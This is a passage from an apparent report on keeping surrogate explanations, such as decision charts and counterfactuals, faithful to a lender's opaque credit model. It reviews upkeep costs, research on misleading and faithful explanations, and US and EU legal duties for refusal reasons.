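3. Recheck the chart on applications that she did not use for fitting, with extra samples of refused applicants and other groups that matter.
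4. Put the new f and the new chart into service at the same moment.
5. Store the identifier with every explanation, along with the applicant's inputs and both models' outputs.
6. Compare identifiers before showing an explanation. If the chart's identifier differs from that of the f that made the decision, the software withholds the explanation.

The identifier has to cover how inputs are prepared, because changing the preparation alone can change f's scores. For example, if an engineer started filling in missing job history lengths with the average instead of zero, some applicants would get different decisions even though the numbers inside f stayed the same.

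The comparison in the last step also helps outside ordinary updates. If the lender returns to last month's f after a fault, it needs last month's chart too. If it tries out a new f on a tenth of applicants, it has to use two charts at once. If someone asks in March why the lender refused her in January, it needs the chart from January to answer her.

Sometimes the lender can't wait for a refit, for instance when it finds that the current f discriminates unlawfully. It should replace f immediately and go without the chart for a few days. Staff could use LIME in the meantime, since it would query the new f. It is harder to deal with a supplier that changes f without notice, because the identifier stays the same. The lender can replay its reference applications every day and treat any change in f's outputs as a new version.

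### What upkeep costs

Suppose each refit takes 50,000 queries to f, each recheck takes 4,400, and the lender does both every week. That is about 2.8 million queries a year (52 × 54,400). They would take about 47 minutes in total if f scores 1,000 applications a second on the lender's own hardware, or cost about $28,000 if a supplier charges one cent per query. Staff time may matter more. An analyst who spends half a day on each new chart would spend over five working weeks a year on this, and everyone who handles applications would have to learn a new chart each week.

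Surrogates for language models take far more computation. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for a model with about one billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Refitting it weekly would occupy those chips about a tenth of the time. The stored activations for the 300 million training tokens would take up about 20 terabytes, or about 4 after compression. Storing them saves time when training reuses them, but an update to the language model would make them out of date, and the researchers would have to generate them again.

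Researchers then have to label the features again. This transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or slightly over a million in total. At one minute each, a person would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years, to label them. Draye and colleagues' library instead collects the texts that activate each feature most strongly and can have a language model draft the labels, but somebody still has to check them. Checking a random sample of 400 would take under seven hours and would estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points, but it would not show which of the other labels are wrong.

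Reusing the old labels is risky. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that few features recur when researchers retrain a transcoder of this size from new random weights. Starting the refit from the old transcoder would probably preserve more features, though perhaps not after heavy retraining.

### Refitting on schedule or on alarm

If f changes four times a year, most weekly refits are unnecessary. Refitting only after those four changes takes about 218,000 queries a year. Monitoring live applications adds no queries, because f scores those applicants anyway.

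Needless refits can also be harmful, because the new chart may show different reasons even though f has not changed. The analyst can avoid this by testing the old chart first and refitting only if it fails.

However, an alarm can miss a change that affects only a group nobody monitors. A scheduled refit might correct the chart for that group even if nobody had noticed the problem. A reasonable compromise is to refit after every known change to f and every confirmed alarm, and to fit a trial chart every quarter in case a change went undetected. The trial chart would replace the current one only if it were clearly more faithful.

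### Repairing old explanations

An operator can also repair individual explanations. This is most useful for counterfactuals, such as "you would have been approved with a debt ratio of 35%", because an applicant may spend months acting on one. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) proposes a method for keeping such advice valid while f changes.

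Let $x_0$ be the original application and $x'$ the altered one that f would have approved. At each check, the method first runs the current f on $x_0$. If f would now approve it, the applicant no longer needs the advice and the method retires it. Otherwise, it repairs $x'$ if f no longer approves it or gives approval a probability below 60%. A repair is one short step:

$$x'\leftarrow x'+0.05\,\frac{2\hat u+\hat r}{\|2\hat u+\hat r\|}$$

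Here $\hat u$ is a direction that should make approval more likely, and $\hat r$ points from $x'$ back to $x_0$, so that the advice stays no further from the applicant's situation than necessary. Both have length 1, and the inputs run from 0 to 1. One way to choose $\hat u$ is to fit a small linear model to f's outputs around $x'$, as LIME does, and follow its slope. Another is to point towards similar recent applicants who had the desired outcome and for whom f also predicts it.

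Suppose an applicant has a debt score of 0.8 and a rent score of 0.5, and the old advice was to lower debt to 0.5. A retrained f puts more weight on rent, and the direction that now helps most is (−0.6, −0.8). The direction back to her original application is (1, 0), so the step is proportional to (−0.2, −1.6). The new advice is a debt score of 0.494 and a rent score of 0.450, so almost all of the extra change is in rent.

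Kostrzewa and colleagues tested this on three artificial data streams. They trained a classifier on 1,000 records, generated counterfactuals, and then updated the classifier on 2,000 more records, repairing the counterfactuals after every ten. The original counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to withstand changes in the model. The table shows the stream with the most damage, in which the boundary between the two classes rotates. The classifier is a logistic regression.

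| Counterfactuals | Still valid at the end | Nearby recent records with the desired outcome | Distance from the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 29% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Repaired, using both kinds of direction | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Generated again by nearest neighbour | 100% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Generated again by RobX | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

On this stream, generating new counterfactuals with RobX was at least as good as repair by all of these measures, but repair was faster. With a tree as the classifier, 200 rounds of repairs took under three seconds, whereas running RobX once at the end took over eight. Nearest neighbour was much faster than either, and its suggestions required about half as much change, but half of the recent people near those suggestions had the wrong outcome. Repair isn't always necessary. On the mildest stream, at least 99% of the unchanged counterfactuals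 remained valid.

The lender should rely on these results cautiously. The streams were artificial, had few inputs and changed gradually, while the lender replaces its whole model once a quarter. Repairing a counterfactual after a replacement might take many steps of 0.05, or the lender might have to generate the advice again. The update rule also doesn't hold unchangeable inputs fixed, so the repaired advice could require an applicant to be younger. A repaired counterfactual describes the current f, so the lender has to keep the original as its record of the old decision.

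### Explainers that need retraining

Some explanation methods train a neural network to produce attributions directly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer φ that outputs SHAP values for any input in one pass. Training minimises the average of

$$\Bigl(v(s)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in s}\varphi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

over inputs x and random subsets s of their features. The quantity v(s) stands for f's output when only the features in s are known. Since f usually can't run with missing features, Jethani and colleagues first train a surrogate that imitates f on partly hidden inputs. The operator then has two additional models that depend on f.

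On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, FastSHAP's explainer took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. Kernel SHAP needs no training in its basic form but took 454 minutes for 1,000 images. FastSHAP therefore saves time over Kernel SHAP only if the operator wants more than about 1,500 explanations before f changes. On another image collection, the break-even point was about 135. Gradient methods took about a minute or less for 1,000 images and need no retraining, although most were worse at identifying the parts of an image that f depends on.

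An outdated explainer is easy to overlook. Unlike LIME, it doesn't query f for each explanation, so it would keep producing attributions for the old f. Jethani and colleagues describe a correction that can conceal the problem. SHAP values should add up to the difference between f's output and a baseline, and the correction divides any shortfall equally among the features. Suppose the current f puts an applicant 8 percentage points above the baseline, but an outdated explainer's attributions add up to only 2. With 60 features, the correction adds 0.1 points to each, which fixes the total but leaves the ranking of the features unchanged. An operator who records the shortfall before correcting it gets a warning with little extra computation, as long as she calculates the shortfall from the current f.

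### Rudin's argument for a single model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the lender should not have a surrogate at all. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it matched f everywhere, it could replace f.
2. People who rely on the surrogate can't tell where it is wrong.
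3. A readable model is often as accurate as an unreadable one.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use a readable model.

A local explanation is the best counterexample to Rudin's claim that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A rule such as "f refuses everyone with a missed payment and a debt ratio above 40%" can be true without exception and still not cover other applicants, so it could not replace f. The claim is easier to defend for a readable surrogate of the whole model, which is what the lender's chart is meant to be. But the claim alone doesn't show that surrogates are unsafe, since few people would object to a chart that was wrong for one applicant in 10,000 if staff knew which one.

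**People can't tell where it is wrong.** Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with f 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any particular one. This is too strong where the outputs disagree, because the lender can run both models on every applicant and withhold the chart's explanation whenever they give different decisions. In the earlier test of 10,000 applications, this would leave 300 of the 1,000 refusals without an explanation, which is inconvenient but better than giving a wrong one. The lender can also print the fidelity of each leaf on the chart, which *ReasonX* defines as the estimated probability that f gives the same output for a case in that leaf.

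Rudin has a better example, in which the outputs match. Most models that predict reoffending don't use race, but they do use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Comparing outputs would not reveal the error, and an outsider often can't run the tests that might. The premise is therefore mostly right about reasons, though mostly wrong about outputs.

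**A readable model is often as accurate as an unreadable one.** Rudin limits this claim to cases such as tabular data with meaningful inputs. Her best evidence for a lender is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an unreadable model of credit default and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. Acun and Nasraoui report a similar result on FICO's home loan data in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*. A sparse logistic regression had an AUC of 0.762, compared with 0.770 for their unreadable model.

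Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is less convincing, because it shows that a simple model can match a secret one without showing that it can match a complex one. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be readable if its owner published it.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. On a limited amount of data, many different models may come close to the best possible accuracy. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. The difficulty is finding them. One approach is to search for the model that minimises

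$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard in general, but Rudin's group found the best three-rule list for the reoffending data in under a minute.

There is also evidence against the premise that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. Ordinary trees were less accurate than neural networks in all of Craven and Shavlik's tests. But trees fitted to the networks' answers closed part of the gap each time, so poor fitting methods seem to have caused some of it. The premise looks much weaker for images and language, although Rudin cites image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Nobody appears to have built a readable model that can do what a large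 language model does, so researchers who study language models still need surrogates.

**High-stakes decisions should use a readable model.** A readable model may lead to better decisions in practice even if it is slightly less accurate on test data. Rudin points out that people type the COMPAS factors in by hand. If they make an error in 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error. With the lender's 60 inputs, the figure would be 45%. A chart that shows four inputs would not help staff find an error in the other 56.

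The main objection to using only a readable model is practical. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. She replies that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. That is plausible for a large bank, but less so for a small lender that rents its model and has no analysts. Acun and Nasraoui add that the advice doesn't help people explain unreadable models already in use.

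One of Rudin's policy proposals would avoid much of this dispute by requiring organisations that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The lender could then see what it would gain from f before paying to maintain a surrogate. If f were one percentage point more accurate, a readable model would make 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications, and the lender could weigh those against the harm from wrong explanations.

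### Training f to be easier to imitate

An operator who wants to keep an unreadable f can train it so that surrogates fit it better. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this called ExpO. During training, ExpO samples random points around each example, fits a linear model to f's outputs there, and adds the squared error of that fit to f's loss. This penalises f for curving in ways that a local linear explanation can't fit.

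On seven regression datasets, ExpO reduced the error of the local surrogates by more than half in many cases, and by about a fifth in the weakest cases. On house prices, the mean squared difference between LIME's surrogate and f fell from 0.140 to 0.057. Prices were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so the typical disagreement fell from 0.37 to 0.24 standard deviations. The accuracy of f stayed about the same or improved slightly.

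A user study suggests that the difference matters to people. Plumb and colleagues asked 54 participants to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one input at a time, with an explanation at every step. Participants needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO model and 11.5 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary ones and 15 had no preference. But participants could change any input and weren't shown the inputs' names, so the task was simpler than a real attempt to qualify for a loan.

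ExpO makes a surrogate more faithful, but the lender still has two models to keep in step. It also improves only local explanations. A different approach is to train f and a global surrogate together. Acun and Nasraoui minimise

$$\text{CE}(f,y)+\text{CE}(g,y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(f,g)$$

plus terms that keep the models' weights small. CE penalises each model for predicting the true outcomes y badly. JS, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that always stays finite, penalises disagreement between the two. On the home loan data, fidelity rose from 0.773 to 0.857 and f's AUC from 0.770 to 0.774. Fidelity here is also an AUC, so 0.857 means that the models' rankings still conflict for about one in seven of the pairs it compares.

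The apparent gain in accuracy is probably noise. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is almost absent, so f should perform much like the original model, but its AUC was 0.759. That differs from the original model's AUC by 0.011, which is more than the reported gain of 0.004.

The effect of λ is clearer on their largest dataset, one million film ratings. The original f had an AUC of 0.808 there, and a logistic regression trained alone had 0.788.

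| λ | AUC of f | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| 0.5 | 0.804 | 0.948 |
| 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.987 |

At first, f becomes easier to imitate while keeping almost all of its advantage over the logistic regression, but with λ at 1 it has lost nearly 80% of that advantage. As fidelity approaches 1, f behaves almost exactly like the readable model, so the lender might as well use the readable model directly. At lower settings, joint training is useful because each training run produces both a new f and its surrogate. The lender still has to recheck the pair and withhold explanations where they disagree.

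### Using a complex model only for training

Seo and Li, in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, use a deep network during training and deploy only a simpler one. The deployed network divides inputs into a few classes and has a linear formula for each:

$$\hat y=\sum_j v_j(x)\,(b_j\cdot x+a_j)$$

A logistic regression calculates $v_j(x)$, the probability that x belongs to class j. To find useful classes, Seo and Li first train the deep network and group its internal outputs, then train the logistic regression to reproduce those groups. For classification, another function converts each formula's result into probabilities. The table gives AUC on test data.

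| Data | Simpler baseline | Deployed network | Version that keeps the deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Flower photographs | 0.822 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.859 |
| Melanoma survival | 0.739 | 0.761 | 0.720 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.815 |

The baseline is a small neural network for the two sets of photographs and a logistic regression for the other three datasets. The deployed network beat its baseline on all five, but the differences on the two medical datasets were not statistically significant. The medical datasets are the most like the lender's, and on them a logistic regression may be nearly as good. The gains were larger on images, where the formulas use patterns detected by learned filters instead of named quantities. A linear formula over hundreds of such patterns is much harder to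 read than one over income and debt.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that building attributions into a network's structure doesn't alone make them meaningful, since they can hide spurious correlations or combinations of inputs. A single-model design removes the risk that g differs from f, but people still have to be able to understand f.

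### Converting an ensemble exactly

If f is an ensemble of decision trees, the lender can in principle replace it with a born-again tree, the smallest single tree equivalent to it. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, show how to find one. The thresholds in the ensemble divide all possible inputs into boxes, within which its decision never changes. If $\Phi(R)$ is the smallest depth of a tree that is correct throughout a region R, then $\Phi(R)=0$ when every box in R gets the same decision. Otherwise,

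$$\Phi(R)=\min_{\text{splits}}\bigl[1+\max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\bigr]$$

The algorithm solves this for small regions and combines the results, using bounds to skip splits that can't improve the answer.

Vidal and colleagues solved the problem for various real datasets, but it quickly becomes harder as the number of inputs and thresholds grows. Ten inputs with ten thresholds each produce 26 billion boxes. The lender's 60 inputs would produce over a billion billion, even with only one threshold each. The resulting tree can also be as deep as all the original trees put together, although this is rare. Ten trees with three levels each could produce one with 30 levels, which would be too large to display on a wall.

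Some of that size is unnecessary in practice. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that these trees contain many regions that do not help to classify samples. The analyst could prune branches that no real applicant reaches, but the tree would then match f only for applicants like those in her data. If the exact tree is small enough to read, Rudin's argument implies that the lender should deploy it and retire the ensemble.

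### Deploying the surrogate itself

The lender could also start making decisions with the chart it already has. The loss of accuracy may be small, since Craven and Shavlik's surrogate trees were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. But a readable model fitted directly to outcomes can do better than a surrogate, as in Eshbaugh's insurance example. The analyst should therefore fit one tree to f's decisions and another to repayment records, and compare the two on actual outcomes.

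With a single model, the lender no longer needs to refit g or check its fidelity. It still has to retrain the tree when borrowers' behaviour changes, and the page on the wall still needs a version number. If the software starts using a new tree and nobody replaces the page, staff will again be explaining decisions with an old model.

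## What divergence costs operators

A chart that no longer matches f harms the lender only when somebody acts on it. An underwriter may then overturn the wrong refusals, an engineer may try to repair a fault that f doesn't have, or an applicant may spend months fixing something that played no part in her refusal.

### Trusting a reason that f did not use

Suppose an underwriter reviews the 700 applicants whom both f and the chart refuse, and approves 50 of them because the chart's reason rests on a recording error. Suppose also that f refused 40 of the 50 because of the same error, and the other ten for another reason, such as high rent. The 40 approvals are sound, but the error doesn't justify the other ten. She can tell the two groups apart by correcting each record and running f again.

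An underwriter can also make a mistake by letting a decision stand. If f refuses people for a reason she would reject, but the chart shows a reason she accepts, she has no cause to look further. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a surrogate with almost perfect fidelity could mislead people about a whole model in this way.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 inputs a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. The model was a set of if-then rules, so people could judge it directly as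 well as through a surrogate. They fitted three surrogates to it, also sets of rules, with different restrictions on the inputs.

In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
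|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model, and the surrogates' fidelity differed by less than two percentage points. The students' written comments suggest that they mostly looked for race and gender in the rules. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

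Each group had only about ten people, so one or two of them could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too wide to be chance. The participants were law students, not judges, and they gave an opinion about deployment without deciding any cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani built the misleading surrogates on purpose, but an analyst could easily build one by accident, for instance by leaving race out of the chart because she assumes f doesn't use it.

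They also prove a condition under which such a surrogate must exist. Let D(a, b) be the share of inputs on which models a and b disagree. Let g be the best readable surrogate for f, and let h be the best imitation of f, readable or not, that uses only acceptable inputs. Then there is a readable surrogate $g_+$ that also uses only acceptable inputs and satisfies

$$D(g_+,f)\le D(g,f)+2\,D(h,f)+\varepsilon$$

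Here ε is the extra disagreement with h that comes from restricting the surrogate to acceptable inputs. It should be small, because h doesn't use the other inputs either. The proof compares f with h and then h with f again, and each comparison adds at most D(h, f). This works because if two models disagree on an input, any third model must disagree with at least one of them.

If g disagrees with f on 1% of inputs, h disagrees with f on 2%, and ε is 0.5%, then $g_+$ has a fidelity of at least 94.5%. The condition holds most easily when acceptable inputs, such as a postcode, predict race well. So a surrogate can leave out discrimination with little loss of fidelity in the same data where hidden discrimination is easiest.

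### True explanations of bad models

In that experiment, the misleading surrogates gave false explanations, citing reasons the model did not use. Many other experiments on AI explanations instead test whether people shown an accurate explanation of a bad model notice that the model is bad. An operator needs to distinguish these problems, because refitting a surrogate can fix a false explanation but can't help someone who misreads an accurate one.

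In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overestimated the chance of pneumonia in older patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. For the biased models, these areas were irrelevant to the disease.

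Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The heatmaps gave clinicians the evidence they needed to reject the predictions, yet most of the harm remained. This result weakens the hope that explanations will expose a faulty model, but it doesn't measure the harm a false explanation does.

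Even true explanations of good models may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. The map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, even though the surgeons were seeing each scan for the third time.

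Another experiment in the review compared LIME with two other methods on 118 people without medical expertise. The method that showed them altered images that would have received a different diagnosis did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But trust is a poor way to choose an explanation, because the law students were most willing to deploy the bail model after seeing a surrogate that left out the inputs they objected to and added ones that the model ignored.

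Studies with favourable results can leave out the cases where an explanation matters most, when the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, a limitation noted in its discussion. If the advice is always right, anything that persuades people to follow it improves their accuracy, including a false explanation.

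None of these medical experiments isolates the harm caused by divergence. To isolate it, researchers would need to give two groups the same predictions from the same model, explain the model accurately to one group and inaccurately to the other, and compare their decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani came close to this design, but studied only a single judgement about deployment.

### Repairing a fault that f does not have

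A surrogate can also mislead people who use it to look for faults. Suppose one branch of the lender's chart declines anyone who has been in a job for less than a year. A manager thinks this is unfair to people who have just changed jobs. In fact, f hardly uses job length. Its actual fault is that it counts a tenant's rent twice if she shares a flat. People in new jobs share flats more often, so the analyst's software used job length as a stand-in for sharing a flat.

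The engineers remove job length from f's inputs and retrain it, and the analyst refits the chart without job length too. The retrained f still counts the rent twice and still refuses nearly all the same people. But everyone concludes that the repair worked, because the branch on job length is gone from the chart. The new chart seems to confirm the repair only because the analyst removed the input that had made the problem visible.

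The engineers could have avoided this by taking 200 refused applicants from that branch, changing only the job length to five years, and running f again. If f changed its decision for only three of them, job length would not be the main problem, and the engineers could try the same test with rent. Each test takes minutes, while retraining and checking f takes days or weeks. Without such tests, a team could waste a lot of work on faults that don't exist, like some of those that Liu and Yang's language model reported.

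Faults that don't appear in the surrogate are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to test for them. An eight-leaf chart can show only a few of f's 60 inputs, so a chart without obvious faults is weak evidence that f has none. The engineers should therefore also test f for concerns chosen independently of the chart, such as race, sex and district.

Lakkaraju and Bastani have a little evidence that this kind of questioning helps. They let six of their remaining law students explore the bail model by asking for different explanations, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one was willing to deploy it. Six people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but one in six is much closer to the 9.1% who would deploy the model after seeing its actual rules than to the 88%.

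### Explanations that help despite their errors

An explanation that is wrong in places can still leave people better informed than no explanation would. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* for explanations that language models write of their own answers. Although these explanations are not fitted surrogates, the researchers compare them to LIME's because both should let a reader predict what the model would do with similar inputs.

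Researchers gave yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. One question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease. Another language model, the *predictor*, saw the question and the first model's answer, then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. It made this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

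If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the researchers' measure is

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, its error rate falls by a third, from 30% to 20%, so the normalised gain is 33%.

Averaged over five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models. The increase was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. By subject, the gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some combinations of model and dataset showed no reliable gain, and in some the explanations made predictions worse.

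Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The gain with the explanations was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped predictors more, with a normalised gain of 30% to 36% compared with 28% to 33% for the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, perhaps because the models reason about these questions in similar ways. This is encouraging for surrogates, which also describe f from outside.

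Despite the average gain, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for 5% to 15% of the pairs. The rate was about 13% to 15% for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

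The predictors were language models, not people, so the study doesn't show that a loan officer or a doctor would make better predictions with these explanations. A person might read the explanations less carefully, or be persuaded by one that sounds sensible, as the law students seem to have been. Some human evidence on fitted surrogates comes from the house-price task that Plumb and colleagues ran, in which participants reached their target in fewer steps when local surrogates fitted the model better.

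The results from Lakkaraju and Bastani and from Mayne and colleagues are compatible because the two experiments tested surrogates for different purposes. The surrogate that hid race agreed with the bail model on 98.2% of defendants, so it would have predicted the model's decisions on ordinary cases very well. It was misleading only about whether anyone should deploy the model. An operator could reasonably use an imperfect surrogate to predict f's decisions next week but refuse to use it as evidence that f is fair.

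### Reasons for refusal in the United States

A false reason in a lender's refusal letter can harm the applicant directly. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular on complex models, a true reason can help her improve her credit status or correct a mistake in the lender's information. If the letter gives her card debt as the reason when f's output was based on her rent, she may pay off the cards and be refused again.

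US rules do not forbid a lender to find its reasons with a surrogate, but the reasons must be accurate for the system that made the decision. The CFPB's commentary on the lending rule sets this requirement and allows various methods of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If she gets 10 points for her payment record and 20 for her debts, and the averages are 35 and 30, her shortfalls are 25 and 10, so her payment record comes first. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants, or use any method whose results are "substantially similar".

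This method suits a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor. An ensemble of several hundred trees has no such points, and the commentary doesn't explain what would count as a similar result for an ensemble. A lender might calculate attributions from f, compare them with the average for people who just passed, and check whether the chart shows the same reasons. That seems a sensible reading of the commentary, but it is an inference.

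The duty is in one respect easier to meet than the report's earlier tests of agreement on reasons, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A surrogate could therefore be wrong about the shape of an effect and still produce an acceptable letter. But the lender must name the right factor. The circular cites another part of the rule, under which the lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if it didn't use that reason.

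High overall fidelity does not establish this. The lender's chart agreed with f on only 70% of refusals, and even where the two models agreed, their reasons could differ.

A surrogate's mistake can also become one of the actual reasons for a refusal. Suppose f refers borderline applicants to an underwriter, who sees a short job history on the chart and refuses one of them. The commentary requires the reasons to come from both the scoring system and the underwriter's assessment. Job history therefore belongs in the letter because the underwriter relied on it, even if f ignored it.

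The circular has weaker legal status than the rule. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular along with 66 other documents, and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The notice says many of the documents misread the law, but doesn't identify the circular as one of them. It also says that the bureau will give low priority to enforcing the withdrawn guidance, and that other federal agencies and the states share many of the bureau's responsibilities.

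NCLC (2025), an article from the National Consumer Law Center, argues that many of the withdrawn documents remain useful in lawsuits, including suits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind the lending rule. The center advocates for consumers, and a court need not accept its view. The circular's main conclusion was that a lender can't defend an inaccurate letter by claiming not to understand its own model. This follows fairly directly from the rule, which requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models.

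The bureau has since amended the lending rule, effective 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes. The amendments remove provisions that supported liability for policies with unequal effects, narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, and restrict some special lending programmes. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal.

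Crosman reports that Colorado's new law requires banks to show customers the data behind a refusal and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant can't correct an entry she never sees, so a bank should take the list of data it shows her from its record of f's inputs.

### Explanations owed in the European Union and Canada

According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the woman in the EU Court's phone-contract case of February 2025 had a good credit score. She therefore had an obvious reason to ask how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached its result.

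The court was interpreting the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's unofficial press release, explains that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It suggests that a company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The lender can produce that kind of explanation by running f, without a surrogate. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 45%. The chart's first question has a cut-off of 40%, so an employee might tell her that 39% would be low enough. If the lender instead runs f on copies of her application with lower debt ratios, it might find that f approves her only at 33% or below. That answer is true of f on the day the lender gives it. If she relied on the chart and lowered her ratio to 39%, f would still refuse her.

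The press release does not discuss surrogates, so whether a surrogate can satisfy the judgment has to be inferred. The requirement for an intelligible explanation supports using one, but the phrase "actually applied" counts against it.

The text of the judgment is less favorable to surrogates than the press release might suggest. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes paragraph 66, which ties the explanation to the use of a person's data "with a view to obtaining a specific result". Under that wording, a chart of how f usually behaves would not be enough by itself. A lender would have a stronger case if it could show that the chart's reasons matched f's for the applicant in question.

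A company can't avoid scrutiny just by calling its model a trade secret. Under the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority that obtained the model f this way could compare it with the explanation directly, without the enormous samples that outside auditors can need. The judgment's heading lists verifying the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

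The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available, and to override it.
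- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

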